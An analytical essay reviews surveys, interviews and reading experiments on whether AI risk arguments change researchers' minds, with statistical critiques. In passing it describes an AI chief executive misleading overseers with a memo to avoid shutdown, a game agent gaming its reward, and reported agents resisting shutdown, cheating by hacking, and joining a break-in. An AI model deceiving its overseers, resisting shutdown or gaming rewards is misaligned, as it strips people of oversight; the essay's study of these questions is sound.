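Agreement that AI risk should be a global priority probably has little room to rise in a group like this, so a very persuasive course and an unpersuasive one will produce similar results. A question about probability leaves more room, since someone at 20% can still go to 60%. Woodside's question avoids this limit in another way, because people who already think a problem is important can always say that it now seems more important. That may be partly why he got 44 positive answers from such a well-prepared group.

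Students' prior interest can also bias survey results in either direction. As with the applicants to Barak's course at Harvard, any large change in their beliefs may have come before the first day. A survey would then measure only the effect of ten more weeks, which could make the arguments look less persuasive than they are. But applicants probably found the arguments plausible when they first met them, since someone who read a book on AI safety and thought it was nonsense is unlikely to give up a summer to hear more. Results from applicants will therefore make the arguments look more persuasive than sceptics would find them.

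Advertising can bring in people from outside the movement, who may know less about AI risk, but they still choose to apply. In 2024, according to Jones, BlueDot bought LinkedIn advertisements at a cost of about £228 for each applicant it accepted. The web page for *AGI Strategy*, BlueDot Impact's current introductory course, quotes the investor and White House adviser David Sacks calling AGI "a potential successor species", so applicants who read the page carefully encounter a short AI risk argument before they fill in the form.

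### Admitting people by lottery

Jamie Bernardi, who helped to run the 2022 course, once wrote that because people take a course they are already interested in, "you'll never know the counterfactual", meaning what they would have done without it. Thomas-Walters quotes him in her audit. "Never" is too pessimistic for a programme with more good applicants than places, because it can draw lots. A lottery to measure belief could work like this:

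1. Staff score the applications as usual. They admit the few people they are determined to have and turn down those who couldn't follow the course.
2. Everyone in between states a probability of existential catastrophe from AI, and rates their worry about nuclear war and pandemics, before learning whether they have a place. An outside researcher keeps the answers and promises not to show them to the admissions staff, since applicants who want a place may otherwise try to sound worried.
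3. A lottery gives half of these people a place now and the other half a place in the next round.
4. Both halves answer the same questions when the first course ends, for the same small payment, and before the second half starts.

Applicants who lose the lottery are the control group, so the difference between the two groups measures the effect of being offered a place. The researcher has to keep dropouts in the group the lottery put them in, or she would be comparing everyone who lost with only the most dedicated winners. Suppose the winners' average estimate ends up 6 points above the losers', and 60% of the winners finished the course. If the course had no effect on those who left early, it raised the estimates of those who finished by an average of 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 points. The true figure would be a little lower, because a student who drops out in week nine has already learned something.

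ML Safety Scholars had over 450 applicants for just over 100 places, enough to admit 100 people by lottery and compare them with 100 who were not selected. If applicants' estimates of AI risk varied as much as those of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, an effect would need to be about 6.5 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Adjusting for applicants' answers to the first survey would reduce that to about 4 points, if those answers had a correlation of 0.8 with their later ones.

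Some applicants who lose the lottery would study anyway, perhaps by working alone through the course materials that the Center for AI Safety put online for anyone to use. Comparing winners with losers would then measure what teachers, deadlines and classmates add to private reading, so researchers should use the second survey to ask the losers what they had read.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who scored just above the cut-off with those who scored just below it. This requires no lottery, but it assumes that the two groups are nearly alike. Researchers could use old records to study careers, because they can look up where past applicants work. Beliefs about AI risk have no similar public record, so a study of beliefs would have to survey both groups in advance. Most programmes are too small to have many applicants near the cut-off, so she suggests combining several programmes.

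Her readers disagreed about whether programmes should go further and randomise admission. One wanted a programme to choose among its best applicants at random for a single round, but admitted that this would be harsh on those who lost. In reply, a commenter defending MATS, a selective research fellowship, argued that AGI may be only a few years away and that even slightly weaker fellows would be a serious loss. That objection is serious for a fellowship that pairs a few dozen people with senior researchers, but much weaker for an introductory course, where losing means waiting a few months. Staff may also give up little by drawing lots. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who looked back at his ratings of 60 junior colleagues and found that he had first rated the two strongest "somewhat above average" and "below average".

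A lottery among applicants would still leave out the sceptics who never apply. To include them, researchers would have to recruit people who don't care about the subject, probably by paying them, and then draw lots among those people. Woodside, whose students received a stipend, suspected 19 of them of plagiarism and thought the stipend had probably made it more common. But five students told him they had joined mainly for the stipend. They would have been the most useful people in the class for a study of persuasion, though Woodside regarded them as a small cost of supporting the others.

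## Interviews with 97 machine-learning researchers

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, recruited AI researchers by unsolicited email and interviewed 97 in February and March 2022. Gates presented the alignment problem and instrumental incentives to nearly all of them and asked what they thought. According to the project page, *Interviews*, 92 were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. The other five were recommended to Gates. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes them as generally more senior people who had thought about alignment an unusual amount.

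The interviews took place over Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates paid participants for at least the 11 interviews whose transcripts came out first.

Most interviewees were early in their careers. The group included 38 PhD students and only 3 full professors, and the median age was about 30. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Even if Gates picked the names at random, the sample was partly self-selected, because the people who replied were probably more curious about the far future than those who didn't. But they were still much closer to an ordinary audience than the applicants to an AI safety course were.

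### What the researchers heard

Gates began with easy questions about the researcher's work, what excited and worried them about AI, and what the world might look like in 50 years or more. Gates then gave a short speech about AGI, loosely described as very general systems, perhaps able to replace all current human jobs. The speech noted that the deep learning boom had begun in 2012, and that ten years later OpenAI's GPT-3 could write text, translate, and do some programming and maths. If money, talent and better hardware kept coming, the same approach might eventually produce an AI scientist or an AI chief executive, or the field might first need a new approach. Gates then asked whether the researcher thought this would ever happen and, if so, when.

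Of the 97 researchers, 73 said at some point that it would. Among those 73, 32% gave a date within 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years, 18% said more than 200, and 28% gave a very wide range. (Some people gave more than one answer.)

Gates then used the AI chief executive to illustrate both arguments. In the alignment problem example, the AI's owner tells it to maximise profit, but also to try not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Researchers currently find it hard to express such wishes in mathematics that a system can optimise, and that may not change. Gates asked what the interviewee thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

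Gates also asked about the argument that systems such as an AI chief executive will have an incentive to avoid being switched off or limited, and that this too is dangerous. In the example, the AI's plans fail when people shut it down. It needs human approval, and the humans want a one-page memo, so it writes one that leaves out some of the information. It misleads people because that helps with the job they gave it, even though nobody has given it a survival instinct.

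Finally, Gates asked many of the researchers whether they would work on alignment and whether they had changed their mind about anything during the call.

### How most people could both accept and reject an argument

Gates asked what people thought of each argument rather than asking for a yes or no. A tagger later read the transcripts and marked each place where someone treated an argument as valid or invalid. The same person could be marked both ways, so the totals overlap. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid and 58 called it invalid.

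| | Alignment problem | Instrumental incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who responded | 95 | 91 |
| Called it valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |
| Did both | at least 18 | at least 15 |
| Called it valid and never invalid | at most 37 | at most 40 |

The last two rows follow from the others. Since 55 and 58 add up to 113, and only 95 people responded, at least 18 people must be in both groups.

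A researcher can be counted as both agreeing with an argument and objecting to it. They can object, hear Gates's reply and concede the point, or agree at first and then think of a problem. They can also hold the same view throughout, because each argument has two parts. A researcher may be sure that systems will miss what their designers intended, having seen their own models do so, and still doubt that this is dangerous.

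In later comparisons, the team counted anyone who had ever called an argument valid as accepting it. By that rule, 58% accepted the alignment argument. If the team had counted anyone who ever called it invalid as rejecting it, at most 39% would have accepted it. Neither rule is wrong, but a reader who sees only one figure could easily misjudge whether most researchers agreed. The team's own summary, that participants were "pretty split", is fairer than either figure.

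Thirty of the 55 interviewees who called the alignment argument valid had never heard of AI alignment. About half of those new to the term called the argument valid, and those who knew the term were only somewhat more likely to. So the argument can seem reasonable to researchers on first hearing. But they may have meant only that it made sense, and Gates didn't ask anyone how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

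Acceptance also varied by field. More than half of the researchers in computer vision and in language processing never called the alignment argument valid, compared with fewer than one in five of those working on present-day safety, fairness or privacy. Most of these groups had fewer than 20 people, so the exact percentages mean little. Researchers from higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments. But the team compared dozens of characteristics, so some would have appeared to matter by chance.

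### What the researchers objected to

All of these interviews took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The best-known language model was GPT-3, and several objections were reasonable given what models could do at the time. Some of them no longer hold up well.

Twenty-one researchers said that AGI would never come, and never gave a date for it. Their most common reason was that they couldn't see it happening from the progress so far. Gates had answered this in the opening speech, saying that the current approach was only ten years old and had already come a long way. Later progress has weakened this objection more than any other. An AI system now appears to have solved a famous open problem in mathematics. That is still a long way from replacing every worker, but anyone who said in 2022 that they couldn't see AGI coming would have to reconsider.

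Researchers who thought AGI would never come were also less likely to accept the two arguments, so some of them might be more receptive now that chatbots have improved. However, many researchers who did expect AGI still rejected at least one argument because of other objections, which better chatbots wouldn't have resolved.

**We'll test it and fix it.** Some researchers expected engineers to solve alignment in the normal course of their work, or to catch any problems before releasing a system. Gates (2022) replied in a talk at Stanford that June that trial and error has worked so far because people can switch off a faulty system and try again. If a capable system has an incentive to prevent that, "we may only have one shot". *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise argues, in more detail, that engineers must align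 a system before it is powerful enough to kill them, and can never thoroughly test their methods in the conditions that come afterwards.

This reply persuades only people who already accept the idea of instrumental incentives. Later progress hasn't settled the matter, because the reply is about systems more powerful than any that exist, and the faults testers find today can support either side. Such faults show that systems go wrong in unexpected ways, but also that testers notice when they do.

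One of the two most common objections to instrumental incentives was that nobody would design an AI that way. Researchers raised the same objection to the alignment problem. They thought developers would choose a training objective that didn't reward dangerous behaviour. In the talk, Gates gave the example of a boat in a racing game called CoastRunners. Its designers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, so it went round in circles in a corner of the course, collecting bonuses. The designers didn't realise they were rewarding this behaviour. Similarly, the AI chief executive in Gates's script tries to avoid being shut down, although nobody designed it to.

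The evidence since 2022 is mixed. Chatbots usually understand what people mean, which makes it harder to imagine a system causing a disaster by taking an instruction too literally. *Foom & Doom 2* says that researchers who work on language models now commonly dismiss, and even mock, the idea of such "literal genie" failures. The essay predicts that future systems will learn mainly by pursuing rewards, which programmers write in code rather than in ordinary language, and that the failures will therefore return.

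Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* reports that some frontier AI agents resisted being shut down even when told not to, and that they sometimes cheated at chess by hacking their environment. Palisade is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk, and the report comes from a request for donations. But its results weaken the claim that sensible developers will avoid such behaviour, since presumably no developer intended it. They don't show that most systems would resist shutdown, or that any could succeed.

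The other common objection to instrumental incentives was that people, or other AI systems, would oversee the AI and step in. Gates included the misleading memo in the script to try to answer this in advance, because an overseer who relies on the system's own reports may see nothing to object to. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* distinguishes between overseeing systems that are less intelligent than their overseers and overseeing systems that are smarter. Overseeing the less intelligent ones shouldn't be that hard, because the overseers can check their work and correct mistakes, but a smarter system's actions may be too complex for them to understand. Progress since 2022 provides little evidence about whether people can oversee such systems. There is also somewhat less reason to hope that AI systems will keep one another in check after hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in the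 same break-in in 2026, although a system built specifically to watch the others might behave differently.

Some researchers thought that a slightly misaligned system would be good enough. Others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, so a misaligned AI might be no worse than the people and institutions society already tolerates.

David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, was one of two interviewees who let Gates publish their transcripts under their names. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), he said his favourite analogy for the danger of AI was that primates once produced humans, who were "very slightly smarter than them, and very slightly unaligned", and monkeys no longer have any say in their own future. He also doubted that human institutions were much comfort. He thought the world could end up in a permanent dystopia like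 North Korea with or without AI, and wondered "why AI safety people don't talk more about runaway governments".

Duvenaud said all this before Gates presented either argument, so the interview didn't persuade him of it. He called himself a "hanger-on" to the AI safety world and was far from typical of the interviewees. He guessed that expensive AI systems would do some intellectual work reasonably well within five or ten years, and that everything would change quickly five or ten years after that, though it might well take a decade or two longer. He added, "I'm not happy with that." Most of the interviewees who expected AGI thought it was much further away.

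**Other dangers are worse.** Seventeen researchers were more worried about people misusing AI than about AI with the wrong goals, and 11 thought humanity faced more dangerous large-scale risks. These are claims about priorities, so a person can make them and still accept both arguments. AI's recent progress hasn't weakened them, because a more capable system is also more useful to a criminal or a dictator.

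### Would they work on it?

Fifty-five researchers gave some answer about working on alignment. Three already worked on it, and another 13 were potentially interested but mostly wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or an incentive. Those who weren't interested tended to say that they had other priorities or would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Such examples would be easier to give now than in 2022.

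Among the 50 people who responded to questions about both the alignment argument and working on alignment, 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested in alignment work or already did it, compared with 31% of those who had never called the argument valid. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unconvinced about working on alignment, to avoid annoying them, so the unconvinced people who were asked were probably unusually open to the idea. This could hide a real difference between the two groups.

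### Changing their minds during the call

Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 (41%) said they had changed their mind about something during the interview. This is a high figure for a conversation of less than an hour, and it needs several corrections.

Gates added the question partway through the project and avoided asking people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated. If none of the other 39 interviewees changed their minds, the share falls from 41% to 25%. The true share could be higher than 25%, since some of the 39 were interviewed before Gates added the question.

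The question also covered a change of mind about anything. A researcher who had never thought about AGI and now expected it in 150 years could say yes, and so could one who now thought the risk was smaller. So we can't assume that the arguments made all 24 more worried.

The researchers were also answering the person who had just spent most of an hour explaining the arguments to them, and who may have been paying them. In notes published with the first transcripts, Gates compared the interviews to therapy, where the relationship between two people affects how open they are, regardless of how persuasive the arguments are. Gates thought it had helped to be friendly, to know the arguments well and to have a post at Stanford. A less agreeable interviewer using the same script might have got much less than 41%.

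The transcripts contain another sign of change that doesn't rely on self-reports. Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never happen, and nine of them also estimated when it might. The team checked four of the nine and found that the estimate came later in the conversation, which is consistent with a revised view. The team didn't check the other five, who could have moved from a date to "never".

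Even if all nine had moved towards expecting AGI, four of them moved only as far as "more than 200 years", which for most practical purposes is the same as never. Three said 50 to 200 years and two said less than 50. Those two changed the most, from thinking AGI was impossible to thinking it could happen within their careers, or at least their students' careers, but they were only two of the 97 researchers interviewed.

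Gates noticed that people who hadn't thought about AGI before seemed more likely to revise their estimates, which makes sense because a first guess is easy to give up. So some of the apparent persuasion may have been people forming an opinion for the first time. A survey with a "don't know" option could have distinguished this from a real change of mind.

Gates could have made the interviews much better evidence by asking everyone, before the call and again at the end, when they expected AGI and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. A randomly chosen half could have given their second answers just before hearing the two arguments. They would have served as a control group that had the same friendly interviewer and heard the same speech about AGI. Gates did ask people five to six months later whether the interview had had any lasting effect, but had no earlier probability estimates for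 comparison.

### How far to trust the tags

*"AI Risk Discussions" website*, the announcement of the project's site, credits Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang with tagging the transcripts and Maheen Shermohammed with the quantitative analysis. The team called the tagging "somewhat haphazard". Huang did most of it, and Gates helped and made occasional corrections but didn't check all of it. Neither was blinded, so they could see a participant's earlier answers, which might have influenced whether they tagged an ambiguous reply such as "I suppose that could happen" as "valid".

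It's hard to say how much this matters. A remark like "that's nonsense" is easy to tag, but two careful readers could differ on the most interesting transcripts, in which someone both agreed and disagreed. Some of the categories were also very broad. The team added a warning about the most common reason for rejecting the alignment argument, that people would solve the problem in the normal course of AI development, because it covered such a mixture of replies.

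Other researchers can check the tagging, because 83 interviewees agreed to share anonymous transcripts and the team has invited others to tag them more systematically. Two new readers could each tag all 83 transcripts independently and then report how often their tags matched.

The team also used the transcripts to build an interactive walkthrough, written mostly by Lukas Trötzmüller. Readers say whether they agree with an argument, choose their objection and read a reply. The walkthrough records whether they found each reply plausible, so it could provide data on which objections people will give up. Trötzmüller and Gates weren't sure this was a good way to talk to people. They worried that offering a few fixed objections, each followed by a long rebuttal, might make some readers more resistant. A live conversation may avoid this kind of backfire because the interviewer can see when to stop.

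### A hundred more conversations

Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, had between 100 and 200 conversations with academics, mostly other PhD students, in settings ranging from short chats at a poster to invited talks and group meetings. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) relies on his impressions rather than transcripts and doesn't say what share of the academics agreed with him. His account is weaker evidence than Gates's, but it is a useful comparison because he approached people in a different country and in less formal settings.

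The two accounts agree on many points. Most of the people Hobbhahn talked to were more open to the subject than he had expected, and they worried more about people misusing AI than about accidents. He often heard the intuition that "AI is just a tool and will just do what we want", which is close to the objection that nobody would design a dangerous objective. In a reply to a commenter, he said that academics who took safety seriously also tended to believe that AI would soon transform the world. In Gates's interviews, belief in AGI similarly went with accepting the arguments.

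Hobbhahn's and Gates's findings on seniority seem to conflict. Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive, and suggested that this was because they had status to protect and had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. Among Gates's interviewees, those who accepted both arguments had notably higher h-indices, a measure of how much a researcher's work is cited. Neither finding is strong, because Hobbhahn had talked to only a handful of professors and Gates to three full professors. Both could also be true, since a well-cited researcher at a leading university may find the arguments sensible while an older professor elsewhere dismisses them.

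When Hobbhahn began with extinction, people were less likely to take him seriously, and some thought he only wanted attention. They were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of understanding what goes on inside a model or of controlling a powerful one. He also did better once he stopped trying to convince people and just explained why some researchers were worried. He compared getting a hard sell to being offered a fake Gucci bag. Gates's script happened to fit this advice, because it asked for opinions on an argument and used the word "dangerous" rather than "extinction".

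One commenter asked whether Hobbhahn's own poster, which mentioned "catastrophic outcomes", wasn't alarmist too. He replied that many of his conversations did reach extinction, but only after half an hour on other things. Another commenter thought that leaving extinction out would give people mistaken ideas of what AI safety is about. This is a problem for measurement as well as honesty, because someone counting sympathetic reactions at a poster could easily mistake a PhD student's agreement that neural networks are hard to understand for acceptance of an AI risk argument.

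Hobbhahn thought these conversations had become much easier over about three years, even before ChatGPT. He suggested that models had become good enough for people to imagine the danger. He also suggested that he might have improved his pitch, gained status as a PhD student or lowered his standards. In a later comment, after talking mainly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, he wrote that people had become much more receptive, but he guessed that fewer than one in ten did anything meaningful about the risk or helped spread the message.

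## Two reading studies with machine-learning researchers

In an interview, the effect of the arguments is hard to separate from the effect of the person presenting them. Having researchers read the arguments removes the influence of a friendly interviewer, though the writer's reputation can still sway them. Two studies have done this with machine-learning researchers, but neither shows much about how far the arguments change minds, because one didn't measure this and the other had too few participants.

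### Eight introductions to AI risk

After the 97 interviews, Vael Gates ran a small pilot study with Collin Burns, described in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). They picked researchers at random from those who had published at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and about 28 read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. The participants were paid, but the material was meant to take about three and a half hours, so those who agreed were probably more patient with the subject than most of their colleagues.

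The participants rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns combined the three ratings into one ranking. Everyone read the pieces in the same order.

| Rank | Piece | Place in the reading order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI* (first posts of a blog series) | 3 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | 7 |
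| 3 | Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | 2 |
| 4 | John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | 8 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 1 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* (talk) | 6 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | 5 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | 4 |

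Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ranked highest on all three ratings. Carlsmith, a philosopher, ranked last on liking and informativeness and tied with Cotra for last on agreement. Carlsmith's talk was a short version of the report that students read in ML Safety Scholars.

In written comments, participants repeatedly said that they wanted to hear from AI researchers and that they disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk or fears. They also wanted writers to be "realistic" rather than "speculative" and to offer empirical evidence. Gates and Burns pointed out that Christiano's, Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces are popular among effective altruists, and concluded that what appeals to that movement may not work on machine-learning researchers. They called for more short technical primers and more lists of problems that researchers could start on immediately.

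Those are sensible suggestions, but the ranking is weaker support for them than it looks. A commenter tested the gap between the top two pieces on the liking scale, where Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4, and found that chance would produce a gap at least that large 29% of the time. The commenter's test assumed that different people had rated each piece, when the same people had rated both. A test that accounted for this would be more sensitive, but if each person's two ratings had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would still be about 14%. The gap between first and second place is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Gates considered doing a formal test but couldn't work out how to handle three ratings per person per piece, and published the summary statistics and raw data instead.

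The reading order is a bigger problem. The pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith ranked lowest, and participants went through them one after another in the middle of the list. Researchers may dislike that kind of material, but they may also have been tired by then, or one annoying talk may have put them in a bad mood for the next two. Because all participants followed the same order, there is no way to tell which explanation is right. One commenter suspected that newcomers would react differently to Carlsmith's argument if they met it first rather than last.

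The order of the materials also put Carlsmith at a disadvantage. Just before his talk, participants read a series by Steinhardt, a respected colleague. It contrasts an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from the faults of existing systems, with a philosophy approach, which relies more on thought experiments about very advanced ones. Some participants might have called a philosopher's talk "philosophical" anyway, but they had already seen that label in Steinhardt's series.

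Participants could also see who had written each piece. A machine-learning researcher may well find a claim insightful from Schulman that they would find speculative from a stranger. Gates's own second place is especially hard to interpret, because Gates was running the survey and hadn't yet paid the participants. Gates doubted that this mattered much, because participants had been happy to criticise things in their comments. That seems fair, although it was easier for them to criticise Carlsmith, who wasn't paying them.

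### Liking a text and being moved by it

Even a perfect version of this study would have measured approval rather than changes in belief. The agreement rating comes closest to measuring belief, but it doesn't show what participants believed beforehand. A researcher who has worried about alignment for years might give Bowman's essay a 7 without changing her mind about anything. Her colleague might watch Carlsmith's talk, find three flaws in the argument and give it a 3, yet go from thinking extinction is impossible to giving it a 2% chance. Bowman's essay would then have a much higher rating than Carlsmith's talk, even though only the talk changed anyone's beliefs.

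The first commenter on the study suggested asking how much each piece shifted people's views on existential risk. The commenter also noted that some of the better-liked pieces were "less ardent about the possibility of AI x-risk", and that the two most direct ones were probably Cotra's and Carlsmith's. If so, the ranking may partly measure how little each author asked the reader to accept. It is easier to agree that bigger models will behave in surprising ways than that they may wipe out humanity, and a reader's opinion of an essay that makes only the first claim doesn't show whether they would accept the second.

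The commenter's explanation fits the complaints about existential risk but not the whole ranking. Gates's talk came second, though it dealt directly with the arguments for catastrophe and what researchers had said about them. Christiano's talk, an overview of research directions, came sixth even though it was close to what participants said they wanted. The eight pieces also differ in author, length, format and position in the reading order, so several other explanations fit about as well.

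It's unclear which kind of text would change more minds. The commenter thought gentler introductions might be more persuasive, but might also lead people to work on topics less relevant to extinction. A mild essay could make a researcher more receptive to a stronger one six months later, or it could leave her thinking that AI safety is a branch of software testing. The study had no follow-up that could show which of these happens.

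Another commenter objected that the study seemed to presuppose that the arguments were right and only the framing needed work. After quickly scanning some 60 pages of written answers, this commenter thought that many participants knew the basic case for AI safety and were not convinced by it. Gates replied that the two groups may want different things, and that even if the risk is high, someone with a selfish outlook could still rationally work on AI.

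A much larger survey found something similar with Russell's essay. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, Grace reports, researchers read a short summary of his version of the alignment problem, in which an AI takes its instructions too literally. Of those asked, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. These views are compatible because a problem can be important and hard but premature to work on, so a campaigner who saw only the importance ratings would expect far more recruits than there are.

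### An experiment with a control group

Severin Field, a researcher on a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, surveyed 111 experts and asked about their beliefs before and after a reading (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). Field sent about 1,090 invitations, mostly to people who had published at NeurIPS. Field also wrote to about 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and members of the Cambridge fellowship, and the fellowship members made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

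Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came from Gates's interviews. Field had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, extract the main objections from 42 transcripts and then turned the nine most common into short claims. Where the claims mentioned AGI, it meant AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The survey software then gave each participant one of four short texts at random:

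- Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, the essay that Gates and Burns had also used
- an excerpt from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning that is mostly about other technologies
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a WIRED news story, *A New Trick Could Block the Malicious Use of AI*, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the control

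The reading took less than five minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the nine statements again and said how plausible and convincing they found the text.

The table gives the answers to six of the statements before the reading.

| Statement | Agreed | Mean, academics | Mean, industry | Mean, safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
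| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

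Since 43% and 77% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of participants must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, so neither statement alone is a good guide to how worried someone is.

After the reading, participants agreed slightly less that the risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned, but none of the changes was statistically significant. They responded to Aschenbrenner's scenario much as they did to the WIRED story. They found Russell's essay the most convincing of the four readings, but it didn't detectably change their views more than the others did. The same essay ranked only fifth of eight in Gates and Burns's study, though it was compared with stronger readings there.

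Some of Field's readers also wrote what they found implausible. One said there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Two others objected to extrapolating from trends in computing, a method central to Aschenbrenner's case.

Field suggests that readers responded better to expert-backed arguments than to alarmist scenarios or media pieces. But there was only one text of each kind, so the result could just as easily reflect a preference for Russell's writing.

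### What the null result can exclude

Field took the lack of movement in participants' beliefs as evidence that experts' worldviews resist change, and suggested that people may be defensive. The experiment was too small to support this interpretation.

Only 87 of the 111 participants got past the reading, which makes about 22 people per text. An experiment has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the true difference between two groups is about 2.8 times its standard error. For two groups of 22, that comes to

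2.8 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.85 standard deviations

On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the standard deviation was 1.19, so the required difference of 0.85 standard deviations is about one point on the five-point scale. For example, the average reader of Russell would have had to move from "neutral" to "disagree" while the average reader of the WIRED story did not change. Very few texts shift opinions that much in five minutes. If the participants had given probabilities, and their answers had varied as much as those of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 0.85 standard deviations would be about 20 percentage points.

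This calculation understates the study's sensitivity a little because it ignores each person's earlier answers, which Field also had. If people's answers before and after reading had a correlation of 0.8, the detectable difference would shrink to about 0.5 standard deviations, or 0.6 of a point. That is still equivalent to the text moving three in five readers by a whole point.

The result is evidence that a few pages of Russell don't move the typical expert by a full step. It is compatible with no effect, a small shift in the opposite direction, or a shift of a quarter of a step toward Russell's view. A quarter of a step would be impressive for a five-minute reading and could matter a good deal if thousands of researchers read it.

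The study may have missed a real effect for other reasons too. Participants answered the same nine statements twice within about 15 minutes, and many would have remembered their first answers and wanted to look consistent. The control text was about malicious use of AI and may have made its readers a little more worried, which would narrow the gap between the groups. Joy wrote mostly about other technologies, so only two of the four texts made a detailed case about AI.

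Other features of the study could have produced a false effect. The consent form told participants that they might read "an AI threat model" and named the AI fellowship behind the project, so they could guess what kind of change would be interesting. Nine statements and three texts also give 27 possible comparisons with the control group, and we would expect one or two to look significant by chance. If Field had found only one significant result, it would have been weak evidence of an effect.

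More than a fifth of participants dropped out before the final part of the survey. By contrast, 95% of those who answered at least one question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey reached the last page. If sceptics were more likely to drop out when assigned Aschenbrenner than when assigned WIRED, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. This is hard to assess because Field doesn't give the number who dropped out for each text.

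A study would need about 140 people per group to detect an effect of a quarter of a step, again assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the two sets of answers. With one essay and one control text, that means around 3,500 invitations at Field's response and completion rates. This is feasible, since AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 researchers in 2023, after finding in a pilot that offering $50 substantially raised the response rate.

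AI Impacts could run a version of the experiment at little extra cost. It already gives different questions to random subsets of its respondents, and some of them read the summary of Russell's argument. It could show the summary to half of them just before the extinction question and to the other half just after. With 660 people in each half, roughly the number who answered the general extinction question in 2023, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 3.5 percentage points. It would test only about a paragraph of argument, but on a real sample of machine-learning researchers.

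### Does unfamiliarity cause scepticism?

Field's survey is better known for finding that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Participants rated how well they knew four AI safety terms. Those more familiar with "instrumental convergence" tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) fairly well or well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

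According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The remaining 16% knew a little. The abstract therefore understates how many experts had heard of the idea. The true share is above 37%, since it includes the 21%, the 16% and some of the 63%.

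Field suggests, based on the correlation, that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, people who teach these courses would mainly need to explain the research. But the correlation could have several other explanations.

The most obvious explanation is that worry causes familiarity. People who fear that AI could end in disaster read about it and learn the vocabulary, while people who think the idea is silly have little reason to. The AI Impacts surveys have the same ambiguity. In the 2023 round, Grace reports, respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them.

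(The paper on the 2023 round also contains a far more dramatic comparison, which readers should ignore. One table has 71% of those who had thought a lot putting more than a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little. Another table gives a median of 5% for both groups on the same question. Both can't be right, because if 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median must be above 10% too.)

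A handful of people may also account for much of Field's correlation. The averages for the safety researchers are consistent with a group of seven. These seven came mostly from a fellowship in AI safety, so nearly all of them presumably knew the terms, and they disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated. If they rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence 2.5 points above everyone else's on the five-point scale, they alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.15, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other hundred or so experts. That correlation would reflect only the unsurprising fact that people who choose a fellowship in AI safety are worried about AI and know the field's jargon. Recalculating the correlation without them would be a quick way to check this.

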